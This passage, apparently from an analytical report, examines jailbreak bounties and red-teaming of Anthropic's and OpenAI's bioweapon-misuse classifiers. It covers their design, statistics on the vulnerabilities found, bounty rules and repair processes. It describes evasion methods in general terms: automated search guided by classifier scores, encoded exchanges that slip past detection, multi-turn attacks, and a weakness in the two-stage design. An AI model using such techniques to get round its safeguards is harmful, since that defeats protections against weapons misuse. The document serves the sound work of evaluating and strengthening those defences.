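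The two-stage system saves compute by running a small classifier on every exchange and a large one on only about one in ten. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, so if they use 1 and 3 units per exchange, the system averages 1.3 units instead of 3. Newer models and engineering improvements accounted for the rest of the savings, and the whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

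One weakness of the design is that an attack the small classifier clears never reaches the large one. Anthropic therefore made the small classifier sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in the company's internal collection. This also produces many false alarms, but a false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, which the user does not notice.

The production system uses an even cheaper first stage, called a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

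probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

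The probe was harder to train than to run, because it has to score an answer token by token, while the training labels mark only whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent estimate of harm during the shared opening. Anthropic gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's estimate of harm was highest, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. Anthropic also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not block an answer.

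When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent. The combination helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. A plausible reason is that an attacker can disguise the text, but the model still has to understand the request to answer it, and its activations reflect some of that understanding.

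In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the two together did better than either. But the red teamers who wrote those exchanges were attacking other systems, and someone who knows about the probe might find ways to evade it. The bounty on the production system was a harder test because participants could adapt.

### What each system costs and how much it blocks

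The table gives the computing cost of each system relative to the older pair, and the share of real traffic that each one refused.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 0.073 percent |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 percent |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036 percent |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050 percent |

Cunningham and colleagues put the extra compute used by the classifiers in the 2025 paper at 23 percent of the compute needed to run the model. If the older pair of classifiers used about the same amount, the production system would add less than 1 percent.

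A stricter classifier is harder to attack, so a fair comparison must account for refusal rates. The older pair refused almost twice as much traffic as the exchange classifier and still let more attacks through, so strictness cannot explain the exchange classifier's better result. Strictness might explain some of the production system's better result, since that system refused about 40 percent more traffic than the two-stage system. All four rates are far below the 2024 prototype's 44 percent. The production system would block about 500 in a million ordinary requests.

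Anthropic measured the production system's rate in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. For the other systems, it used the first week after deployment. Users may have asked about different things in those periods, so a gap as small as 0.036 versus 0.038 percent means little.

### How much the counts can prove

Testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities in each round that chance could have greatly affected the results. Cunningham and colleagues do not give margins of error, so the table below adds 95 percent intervals calculated from the paper's counts.

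| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |
| Three newer systems combined | 8 | 0.0081 | 0.003 to 0.016 |

The calculation assumes that finds are independent and occur at a constant rate per query. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution. If a round would produce λ finds on average, the chance of getting exactly k is:

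e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The production system had one find in 198,000 queries. If the true average for that many queries were 5.57 finds, the chance of one find or none would be only 2.5 percent. That average equals 0.028 finds per thousand queries, the upper end of the interval. At the lower end, the average is 0.025 finds per 198,000 queries, which would leave only a 2.5 percent chance of finding anything.

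The production system's interval includes the observed rates of all the other systems, even those of the two older ones. The result is consistent with either a large improvement or no improvement.

The comparison between the older pair and the exchange classifier is also weak by itself. Participants found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities across the two systems, only two of them in the exchange classifier. If both systems had the same true rate, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time.

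Combining the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had eight finds in 993,000 queries, and the older pair's rate was 2.3 times as high (95 percent interval 0.9 to 6.5). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favor would occur about 4.5 percent of the time. Counting equally unlikely results in either direction raises the figure to about 7 percent. The newer designs are therefore probably better, which also fits the explanation of why the older pair failed, but the counts do not prove it.

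These results give almost no evidence about which of the newer systems is best. At the combined rate of the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, the production system's 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 finds on average, and one or none nearly half the time. Its single find is therefore no evidence that it is harder to beat than the two before it. The clear gain is in efficiency, since the production system uses about one-eighth as much compute as the two-stage system without any visible loss of protection.

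If the production system's true rate is 0.005 per thousand, participants would have to send about 2.4 million queries to show convincingly that it is lower than the older figure of 0.0088. That is twelve times as many as they sent, and it assumes the older figure is exactly right.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the finds are not fully independent. One participant may submit several related attacks, or several people may discover the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) notes that many of the universal jailbreaks found by the company's red teamers exploit overlapping weaknesses. If the older pair's 13 vulnerabilities came from only four or five underlying flaws, its measured rate would depend heavily on whether someone happened to notice each flaw.

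### No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours

Anthropic estimates that participants spent 1,736 hours on the production system, and none found an attack that passed on all eight questions. When a search finds nothing, the rule of three approximates the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of finds as three divided by the amount of searching, which here is about one find per 580 hours. At that rate, participants would have made three finds on average, and the chance of none would have been about 5 percent.

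The same calculation for the 2024 program gave a limit of about one per 1,600 hours. The production system's clean record is therefore weaker evidence than the prototype's, because participants spent less time testing it. However, the production system passed a more realistic test, with a refusal rate low enough for a commercial product.

Comparing attacks per query leads to a similar conclusion. Participants found four attacks on the older pair that passed on every question, or about one per 174,000 queries. If the production system were equally weak, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.1 such attacks on average, with about a one-in-three chance of producing none.

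The hours are uncertain because Anthropic again estimated them from its logs, this time counting five minutes of work for each five-minute slot in which a participant sent a query. By that estimate, participants averaged about 114 queries an hour, or nearly two a minute. Few people could write new attacks that quickly, so participants probably used scripts for many of the queries. An estimated hour may therefore involve more attempts, but less thought, than an hour of typing by hand.

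Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the quickest high-risk find on the production system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest on any other system. This is weak evidence that the production system is stronger, because it had only one such find, and the quickest of 13 finds is likely to be fast even if most are slow. The average for the two-stage system was 33 hours. These times also exclude the hours spent by people who failed.

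Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives comparable times for the public challenge of February 2025. The four successful entrants took an average of 50 hours to answer all eight questions, and none took less than 33. After answering seven, each needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last question. An attack that works on most questions may therefore need a lot of adjustment to work on the rest, so a high-risk vulnerability is not necessarily close to a universal jailbreak.

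### What else changed between rounds

The tests differed in more than their safeguards. Anthropic revised the program's rules before testing the two-stage system and kept the revised rules for the production system. The guarded model also changed, and the participants gained experience. The table shows how each of these changes could have affected the number of finds per thousand queries, independently of the safeguards.

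| Change | Systems affected | Likely effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the eight questions replaced | Two-stage and production | Could raise or lower it |
| Higher top reward, with less for attacks that answer fewer questions | Two-stage and production | More effort on universal attacks, but perhaps fewer reports of narrower ones |
| Free access instead of credits | Two-stage and production | Lowers it, because participants can afford more queries per find |
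| Practice questions and rubrics | Two-stage and production | Raises it |
| Different guarded model | All except the two-stage system, which kept Opus 4 | Uncertain |
| More experienced participants | Probably each later system | Raises it |

Free access could greatly affect the comparison, because participants no longer had to ration their queries. If it doubled the number of queries they sent to find the same attacks, then without it the two-stage system would have had five finds in about 285,000 queries, or 0.0176 per thousand. The older pair's rate was 0.0187, so almost all of the apparent improvement would disappear.

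Returning participants who had already beaten the older pair of systems knew more about its successors than a newcomer would, so a low jailbreak rate against them is more impressive than the same rate against beginners. However, Anthropic can train its classifiers on what participants send, so their best old methods may no longer work.

The guarded model probably matters less than the classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues argue, because the classifiers accounted for most of the protection in the 2024 results. But Zhu and colleagues found that a more capable model can follow a complicated disguise and still give a good answer. Claude Opus 4 is more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exchange classifier may have had the harder task.

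The cleanest comparison is between the older pair and the exchange classifier, because Anthropic tested them with the same questions and rules, but one side has only two finds. Comparing all four systems gives larger numbers but mixes the effect of the new designs with the effects of the new rules.

### Universal jailbreaks found outside the bounty

Expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention these jailbreaks only in a footnote and do not name the experts or say how many jailbreaks there were, how detailed the answers were or how long the work took.

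According to the paper's acknowledgements, three outside organizations red-teamed various versions of the classifiers: two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research organization FAR.AI. They may have made some of the finds, but the paper does not attribute any to them.

Government testers have advantages over bounty participants. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave the government teams direct access to its classifiers' scores. A bounty participant learns only that the system blocked a prompt, but someone who can see the score also learns whether a change made the prompt look more or less suspicious. An automated program can then try many small changes, keeping those that lower the score, until the prompt gets through. Anthropic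 also kept in daily contact with the government teams at critical times, and says that long collaborations help testers find more complex flaws.

These discoveries show that a low rate of finding attacks in a bounty does not limit how many exist. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without finding an attack that worked on every question at close to full detail. By the rule of three, they would find at most about one such attack per 190,000 queries. That may be a fair estimate for those participants with those tools and rewards, but it did not apply to a group of experts with automated search, who found more than one.

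How worrying this is depends on who is likely to attack. A novice is unlikely to match government specialists, and ordinary users cannot see the classifiers' scores. But one skilled person who publishes a working jailbreak could help many people who could never have found it themselves. A developer therefore has reason to care about what the best attackers can do, even if its main concern is novices.

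Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the production system by outside experts. They also do not say whether the same experts attacked it, so the two systems' records are not directly comparable on this point.

### Whether the older pair is the system from the May 2025 bounty

Anthropic's May 2025 bounty also tested classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for the older pair of classifiers could come from this bounty. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, describes the bounty as a pre-launch test of the ASL-3 classifiers. Like the older pair, those classifiers monitored inputs and outputs. The bounty's top reward of $25,000 also matches the lowest maximum reward in the 2026 paper.

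The two tests probably overlap, so the results Anthropic published in May 2025 should not be added to the older pair's 13 vulnerabilities as separate finds. This overlap is an inference, because neither document says that the tests were the same, and their subjects don't quite match. Anthropic says that the ASL-3 classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe the older pair as covering CBRN weapons generally. The number of queries is also surprisingly high for a short program that ended on 18 May, although scripts could explain it.

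Anthropic gave no counts at the time. It wrote in its safeguards report that the bounty and other red teaming had found several ways to extract relevant information. In most cases the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's, "but this has varied". Anthropic said it had identified effective fixes for all of these methods.

Before release, Anthropic also tested the new classifiers against old attacks from external bounty testing, using only attacks that had produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The new classifiers blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. As with the other replays, nobody had adapted the attacks to the new system.

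### Testing whether a jailbreak helps a novice

The safeguards report also describes a small trial of how much a jailbreak helps people who did not develop it. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. It divided them into three groups of eight: one had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a tool that automatically applied an expert red teamer's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

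The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The jailbreak got virology answers out of the model, so the answers were probably too poor to help.

The trial is more direct evidence about harm than a rubric score, because it measures what people could do with the answers. But each group had only eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The group with the jailbreak had technical problems at the start, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. The trial tested only one jailbreak, which may or may not have come from the bounty, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

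### Results from the standing program

Anthropic says the standing program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month by February 2026. The company generally runs a separate bounty before making a major change to its classifiers, which lets it compare designs. If 100 people had split the work on the production system equally, each would have spent about 17 hours, well below the average time per reported universal attack on any of the earlier systems.

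Anthropic confirms in its February report that both the bounty and outside red teamers had found jailbreaks since May 2025, but it does not say how many came from each. It describes the number of universal jailbreaks as limited and says that, in limited testing, most appeared to make the model's answers significantly worse. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that finding none in private forums is harder to interpret, because its investigators may not have gained access to the places where people trade such methods.

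The report lists a top reward of $45,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, but the program's public rules, dated a month later, list $35,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the higher figure applied to a particular campaign.

Only one later result has a published number of hours. SecurityWeek reported that participants tested Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, this rules out a rate above about one per 330 hours, but only for those participants and the conditions they worked under.

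A bounty also tests only the access route that participants are given. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, nearly 80 times the number of queries in all four bounty rounds combined.

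Anthropic later searched the exchanges with another model, and its staff read the most suspicious ones that had not come from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But users on those platforms could have gotten past the classifiers without a jailbreak, and bounty participants could not have discovered the gap because they worked through their own alias.

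## OpenAI's biology bounties since July 2025

OpenAI has published the rules of its biology bounties, but no results are publicly known, so outsiders can judge the design of the test but not the performance of the models. Anthropic, by contrast, has published enough counts and hours for outsiders to check its conclusions.

### The rules and the models in scope

| Program | What participants attack | Questions | Must the attack avoid moderation? | Applications | Testing |
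|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent | Ten, biology and chemistry | Not in the published rules | 17 to 29 July 2025 | From 29 July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Ten, biology and chemistry | Yes | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | From 16 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, biology | Yes | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 |
| Standing program | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July 2026 | A "predefined biosafety challenge" | Not stated publicly | Rolling | From July 2026, with no end date |

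In its first three programs, OpenAI required one prompt that works from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages.

Cutting the list from ten questions to five makes the test easier to pass if the questions are equally hard. A prompt with an independent 90 percent chance of working on each question would work on all ten about 35 percent of the time and on all five about 59 percent of the time. But the test could be harder overall if the five questions are hard enough, and OpenAI has not explained the change.

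The GPT-5.5 program covered the model only in Codex Desktop. An attack that worked in ordinary ChatGPT but not in Codex Desktop did not qualify, so even complete results would leave the model untested in other products.

GPT-5.6 is the latest model that OpenAI has publicly placed in scope. In late October, OpenAI still named only GPT-5.6 in its announcement, although it had released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, on 3 September. OpenAI may have added Astra to the program without announcing it publicly, since it tells participants about scope changes directly.

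GPT-5.6 covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, whose safeguards differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, describes detectors that monitor the internal state of Sol and Terra as they generate text. Luna, the smallest, does not have these detectors and might be easier to attack. OpenAI has not said publicly whether participants may attack all three models.

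Results from a bounty limited to GPT-5.6 would be a poor guide to Astra, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often the models refuse a fixed set of jailbreak prompts when no classifiers protect them. On the most severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3 percent and Astra 98.2 percent. OpenAI generated the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, so the gap on new attacks is probably smaller, but GPT-5.6's own refusals are still much weaker than Astra's.

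### What a winning prompt has to do

In GPT-5.6, a prompt has to get past several checks besides the model's own refusals. A fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained to apply OpenAI's safety policy examines the content and blocks high-risk answers. In Sol and Terra, internal detectors can also pause an answer while another check decides whether it is harmful.

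OpenAI tested this monitoring on a set of difficult biology cases. The system caught 87.7 percent of the harmful cases when checking prompts, 89.7 percent when checking answers, and 94.8 percent overall. If the overall figure counts a case that either check caught, and the two checks missed cases independently, the figure should have been about 98.7 percent. The system missed about four times as many cases as this predicts, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same cases, a shared weakness that a universal jailbreak has to exploit.

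OpenAI has not defined "without prompting moderation" in its public rules. The phrase could rule out only attacks that the system blocks, or also those it only flags for later review. The second reading is much stricter, because a participant might receive all five answers and still fail.

The public rules also don't specify how many times a participant may try each question. Chat models vary their answers, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose a prompt has a 50 percent chance of succeeding each time it is tried on any of five questions. If it must succeed on the first try for every question, it passes about 3 percent of the time. With three tries per question, it passes about 51 percent of the time. Accepted participants may know how many tries are allowed, but readers also need to know this to interpret a result.

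### How a useful attack can fail the test

Suppose a participant finds a method that takes a conversation of about a dozen messages, which the participant has to adapt to each question. It gets good answers to all five questions, taking three hours for each. It fails OpenAI's test because it isn't a single prompt and it depends on earlier messages in the chat.

Another participant spends 60 hours writing one prompt that gets every question answered immediately, and this prompt passes. But if those 60 hours are counted, an attacker with fewer than 20 questions would get all the answers sooner with the first method, and might prefer it even though it earned no top reward.

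The conversational method may also suit a real project better. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it is less concerned about one answer getting past one layer of defense, because an attacker would probably need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". Troubleshooting usually involves follow-up questions, so a prompt could pass the bounty with five good first answers but fail when the user asked why an experiment had gone wrong.

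The moderation condition can also exclude useful attacks. An attack that gets five answers but triggers moderation on the fifth fails, even though the user still has the first four. The user may also keep their account, because OpenAI escalates accounts for review once they reach certain risk thresholds, and a single flag may not be enough.

The strict rule makes a claimed success easy to check, because OpenAI can paste the prompt into a new chat and see whether it works. OpenAI doesn't have to reconstruct a long conversation or decide how much of the result came from the participant's skill. The rule also gives every participant the same task.

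A single prompt is also easy to share. Someone with no skill at jailbreaking can copy it from a post online, whereas the conversational method would require them to learn how to adapt each message. This is a good reason for a program mainly concerned with novices to offer its largest reward for a single prompt, though it doesn't justify ignoring other attacks, which OpenAI can still pay for as partial wins.

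The main drawback of a pass-or-fail test is that failed attempts provide little information. A prompt that gets the model to answer nine of ten questions receives the same result as one that gets no answers, whereas Anthropic's count of high-risk vulnerabilities would distinguish between them.

OpenAI used a more flexible definition of "universal" when outside companies tested GPT-5.6 before release. An attack qualified if it produced forbidden output on multiple examples, as judged by specific criteria and rubrics. OpenAI treated this as a first filter, then tried the attacks that passed on longer cybersecurity tasks to see whether they remained useful. It has not described a comparable second stage for the biology bounties.

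### Testing models after release

All three of OpenAI's fixed-term bounties covered models it had already released. Testing of ChatGPT agent began 12 days after OpenAI announced the bounty and said the model was deployed. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its bounty testing began in mid-September. GPT-5.5 came out in the same week that applications for its bounty opened, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

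Findings from these bounties therefore came too late to delay the model's release. If a participant found a universal jailbreak six weeks after the release of GPT-5.5, an attacker could have been using the same weakness all that time.

Participants tested the product that people were using, although it could change during the test. In both 2025 announcements, OpenAI said it was still strengthening the model's protections, so a prompt that failed in October might have worked in September.

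OpenAI tests its safeguards before release mostly through arrangements other than bounties. Four private organizations began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, before its release on 9 July. OpenAI showed them its safety monitor's reasoning and told them immediately how its classifiers had labeled each message. It says it addressed all their findings before launch.

Before GPT-5.6's release, the UK's AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. These findings concern cybersecurity and do not show that GPT-5.6's biology safeguards were equally weak, but they give developers a reason to have people keep testing after release.

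The bounties can allow more time than private testing and involve a wider range of people. GPT-5.5 participants had 13 weeks, or less if they joined late, while private testers had about five weeks with GPT-5.6 before its launch. But nothing in the public rules suggests that bounty participants could see the monitor's reasoning.

### No known results

There are no known public figures for how many people took part in OpenAI's biology bounties, how many hours they worked or how much they earned. There is also no known public statement on whether anyone won.

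OpenAI has mentioned the programs elsewhere without giving results. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes that model's system card, where OpenAI announced a "public bug bounty program" for selected researchers. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its campaigns on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which includes no findings. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* covers the move to a standing program and its entry terms, but not what earlier participants found. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra describe its automated attacks and its work with outside testers but don't mention the bounty.

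In September 2025, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biology safeguards. These hours should not be counted as bounty work, because OpenAI did not say that the ChatGPT agent bounty was one of the campaigns, and the GPT-5 bounty had not yet started.

In the Astra system card, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. The missing figures for hours spent on attacks matter because they would measure that time. An announcement that nobody had won would not be enough to show that OpenAI had achieved its aim, because failure after 5,000 hours of attacks is much stronger evidence than failure after 50.

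The changes to the program do not reveal its results either. OpenAI might have doubled the reward because nobody had won, because it wanted stronger participants, or because a winner had convinced it that the work was worth more. It might have cut the number of questions because ten were too hard, or because five took less work to grade.

OpenAI's silence about a result is also weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone won, and expects OpenAI to announce the result half the time if nobody won and a quarter of the time if someone did. Hearing nothing should then raise that estimate to 60 percent. If OpenAI's policy is to publish nothing in either case, the estimate should not change.

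Other tests provide some public evidence about the biology safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on before release. It refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 percent compared with 99 percent. These rates can't replace data on how long skilled people needed to find a universal jailbreak.

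### The UK AI Security Institute's testing in 2025

Much more is public about AISI's work on the same safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI's team, which had expertise in both jailbreaking and biosecurity, was also trying to find universal jailbreaks.

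AISI had far more access than bounty participants get under the published rules. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. AISI could also read the safety monitors' reasoning, so it could see why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off some protections during testing so that AISI could attack individual parts of the system.

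AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the cycle repeated. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI used AISI's findings to build special configurations for further tests. AISI could check whether a small change to an attack would defeat OpenAI's repair, which a bounty participant who submits a report may never learn.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or correct its policy enforcement, and others led it to train its classifiers further. AISI used manual and automated attacks to find a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, and OpenAI used the set to measure and improve those systems. AISI also found configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have stopped these attacks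 if the material never reached it.

The ChatGPT agent bounty started on 29 July, while this work was still going on. Its participants may therefore have faced safeguards that OpenAI had already strengthened against some of the best attacks. Even if nobody won, the result would partly reflect AISI's earlier work and would be weak evidence of how the original safeguards would have held up.

The number of reports doesn't measure how many weaknesses an outsider would have found. OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to discover without AISI's access and expertise. The company doesn't give the hours AISI spent, the number of universal jailbreaks or the quality of the answers those jailbreaks produced.

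According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards became substantially stronger over these months. Near the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack that evaded the whole moderation system, and triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI argues that an ordinary attacker would therefore probably attract attention and eventually lose their account.

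That argument is reasonable, but the testing did not directly confirm it, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI. An attacker could also spread the work across several accounts. AISI triggered the flags while developing its attacks, so someone who received a finished attack from another person might trigger few or none.

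## From reports to fixes and release decisions

When an attack passes the grader, the developer knows it worked at least once, on one version of the system. Staff then have to reproduce it, which may take several tries, and find out why it worked. Participants' notes on how they developed the attack help staff see which parts matter.

### Finding the cause

Staff can use the logs to help distinguish three kinds of failure. If the classifier examined the exchange and judged it harmless, the classifier missed the attack. If it flagged the exchange but the user still received the answer, or if it never ran, the surrounding software failed. If the answer is too vague or inaccurate to use, the safeguards may have worked well enough, and the grading is at fault.

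Cunningham and colleagues treat reliable software as a security requirement, because bugs they discovered during development and red-teaming worked as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the complete system in every environment where it runs. Sharma and colleagues did not count the 2024 fault of this kind as a universal jailbreak, but by May 2025 Anthropic recognized jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. It also considered it worse for an output classifier outage to let harmful answers through than for a universal jailbreak to be available for a period. This makes sense, since an attacker needs little skill to exploit an outage.

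Automated tests work well for confirming that an old fault has not returned. But developers add each attack to these tests once they have blocked it, so a system's score can improve while a new kind of attack still works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend that people also attack the system regularly.

### Repairing the system and testing it again

Anthropic divides repairs into two tiers. Adjusting the classifiers often takes one to ten days. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may require a new kind of defense, which takes weeks or months. The company's response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the repair would require, and how the repair would affect legitimate users.

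Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks is more formal. Staff score an attack on four criteria, and the total gives a provisional severity level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower. One criterion is how easily others could find the attack, and an attack that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on it. A closed bounty's secrecy can therefore lower an attack's rating, and a leak would raise it.

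After a report, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of the attack and retrains the classifier on them, so that the classifier learns more than the original wording. Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 program by training a classifier on variations of the earlier half and testing it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

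The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, though putting it into production could take days. It also blocked more harmless material. On one set of difficult biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic expected training on more examples of harmless biology to lower the rate.

The test probably overstates how well retraining would work against new attackers. As with Anthropic's other replays, nobody had adapted the prompts to the new classifier, and both halves came from the same program with the same ten questions. Anthropic acknowledges that the method helps less against attacks unlike those in the training data.

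Anthropic also retrained a classifier after Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities in June 2026. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks their technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

Repairs to ordinary software can be quicker to make and easier to confirm. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and about half the time it could take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Engineers can often show that a repair has closed a flaw in code, whereas retraining a classifier only makes an attack less likely to work.

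Sometimes retraining is not enough. Government testers developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack, because other attacks could have exploited the same weakness.

Outside testers can also check whether a repair works, as CAISI did when it tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Participants in Anthropic's standing program can retry their attacks on the live system after an update. Anthropic planned to use data from the program to evaluate how quickly it could repair jailbreaks.

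### The case for releasing Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 protections. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but could not rule that out because Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests related to CBRN weapons.

The ASL-3 standard requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help people obtain and use CBRN weapons, and create significant obstacles to them. It acknowledged that others might read the standard as requiring more, such as protection against unlikely threats. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. The company claimed that universal jailbreaks had since become significantly harder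 to develop or obtain, but it did not claim that none existed.

Anthropic cites the bounty in support of three of the standard's seven criteria: having several layers of defense, red-teaming the safeguards and monitoring their performance. Under a fourth, which covers models running on other companies' platforms, it says the bounty is not specific to any one environment. The undetected gap on the contractor platforms shows that this is weak support.

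Most of Anthropic's evidence from human attacks was about older classifiers, namely the 2024 prototype and the chemical weapons system in the public challenge. The company warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests.

In the public challenge, jailbroken answers that passed averaged about 69 percent of the unguarded model's score across the eight questions. On one question, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's average. As in the 2024 program, though, entrants probably stopped improving an answer once it passed.

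Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to release. They blocked 99.7 percent of 10,000 examples of harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks. They blocked only 64.6 percent of one public test set and 72.3 percent of another, but Anthropic did not expect them to block everything in those sets, which leave out the most dangerous questions.

The bounty and other pre-release red-teaming tested the updated classifiers more directly. Anthropic released the model after identifying fixes for the jailbreaks this testing found, so the bounty did more to reveal faults than to show that the system had none. Anthropic's published case doesn't specify how many jailbreaks found through the bounty would have stopped the release.

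The case depends heavily on finding and fixing future jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available no more than 10 to 20 percent of the time. For example, if a new one appeared every 50 days, Anthropic would have to fix each within five days to keep availability at 10 percent, or within ten days to keep it at 20 percent.

How much protection this gives depends on whether an attacker needs help over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumes. Someone could ask dozens of questions in an afternoon while a jailbreak worked, but could not yet ask about experiments that would fail later. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out later without the model.

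The company thought an attacker was unlikely to find a highly effective universal jailbreak and keep it private for long. The attacker would have to find it well before bounty participants, other red teamers and people who post jailbreaks online. This argument depends on the bounty attracting people as skilled as the attacker, but outside experts later beat the two-stage system with attacks that bounty participants had missed.

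Anthropic promised to review the whole case at least once a year and before releasing a new model. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken the case, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, would have to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

### Later release decisions

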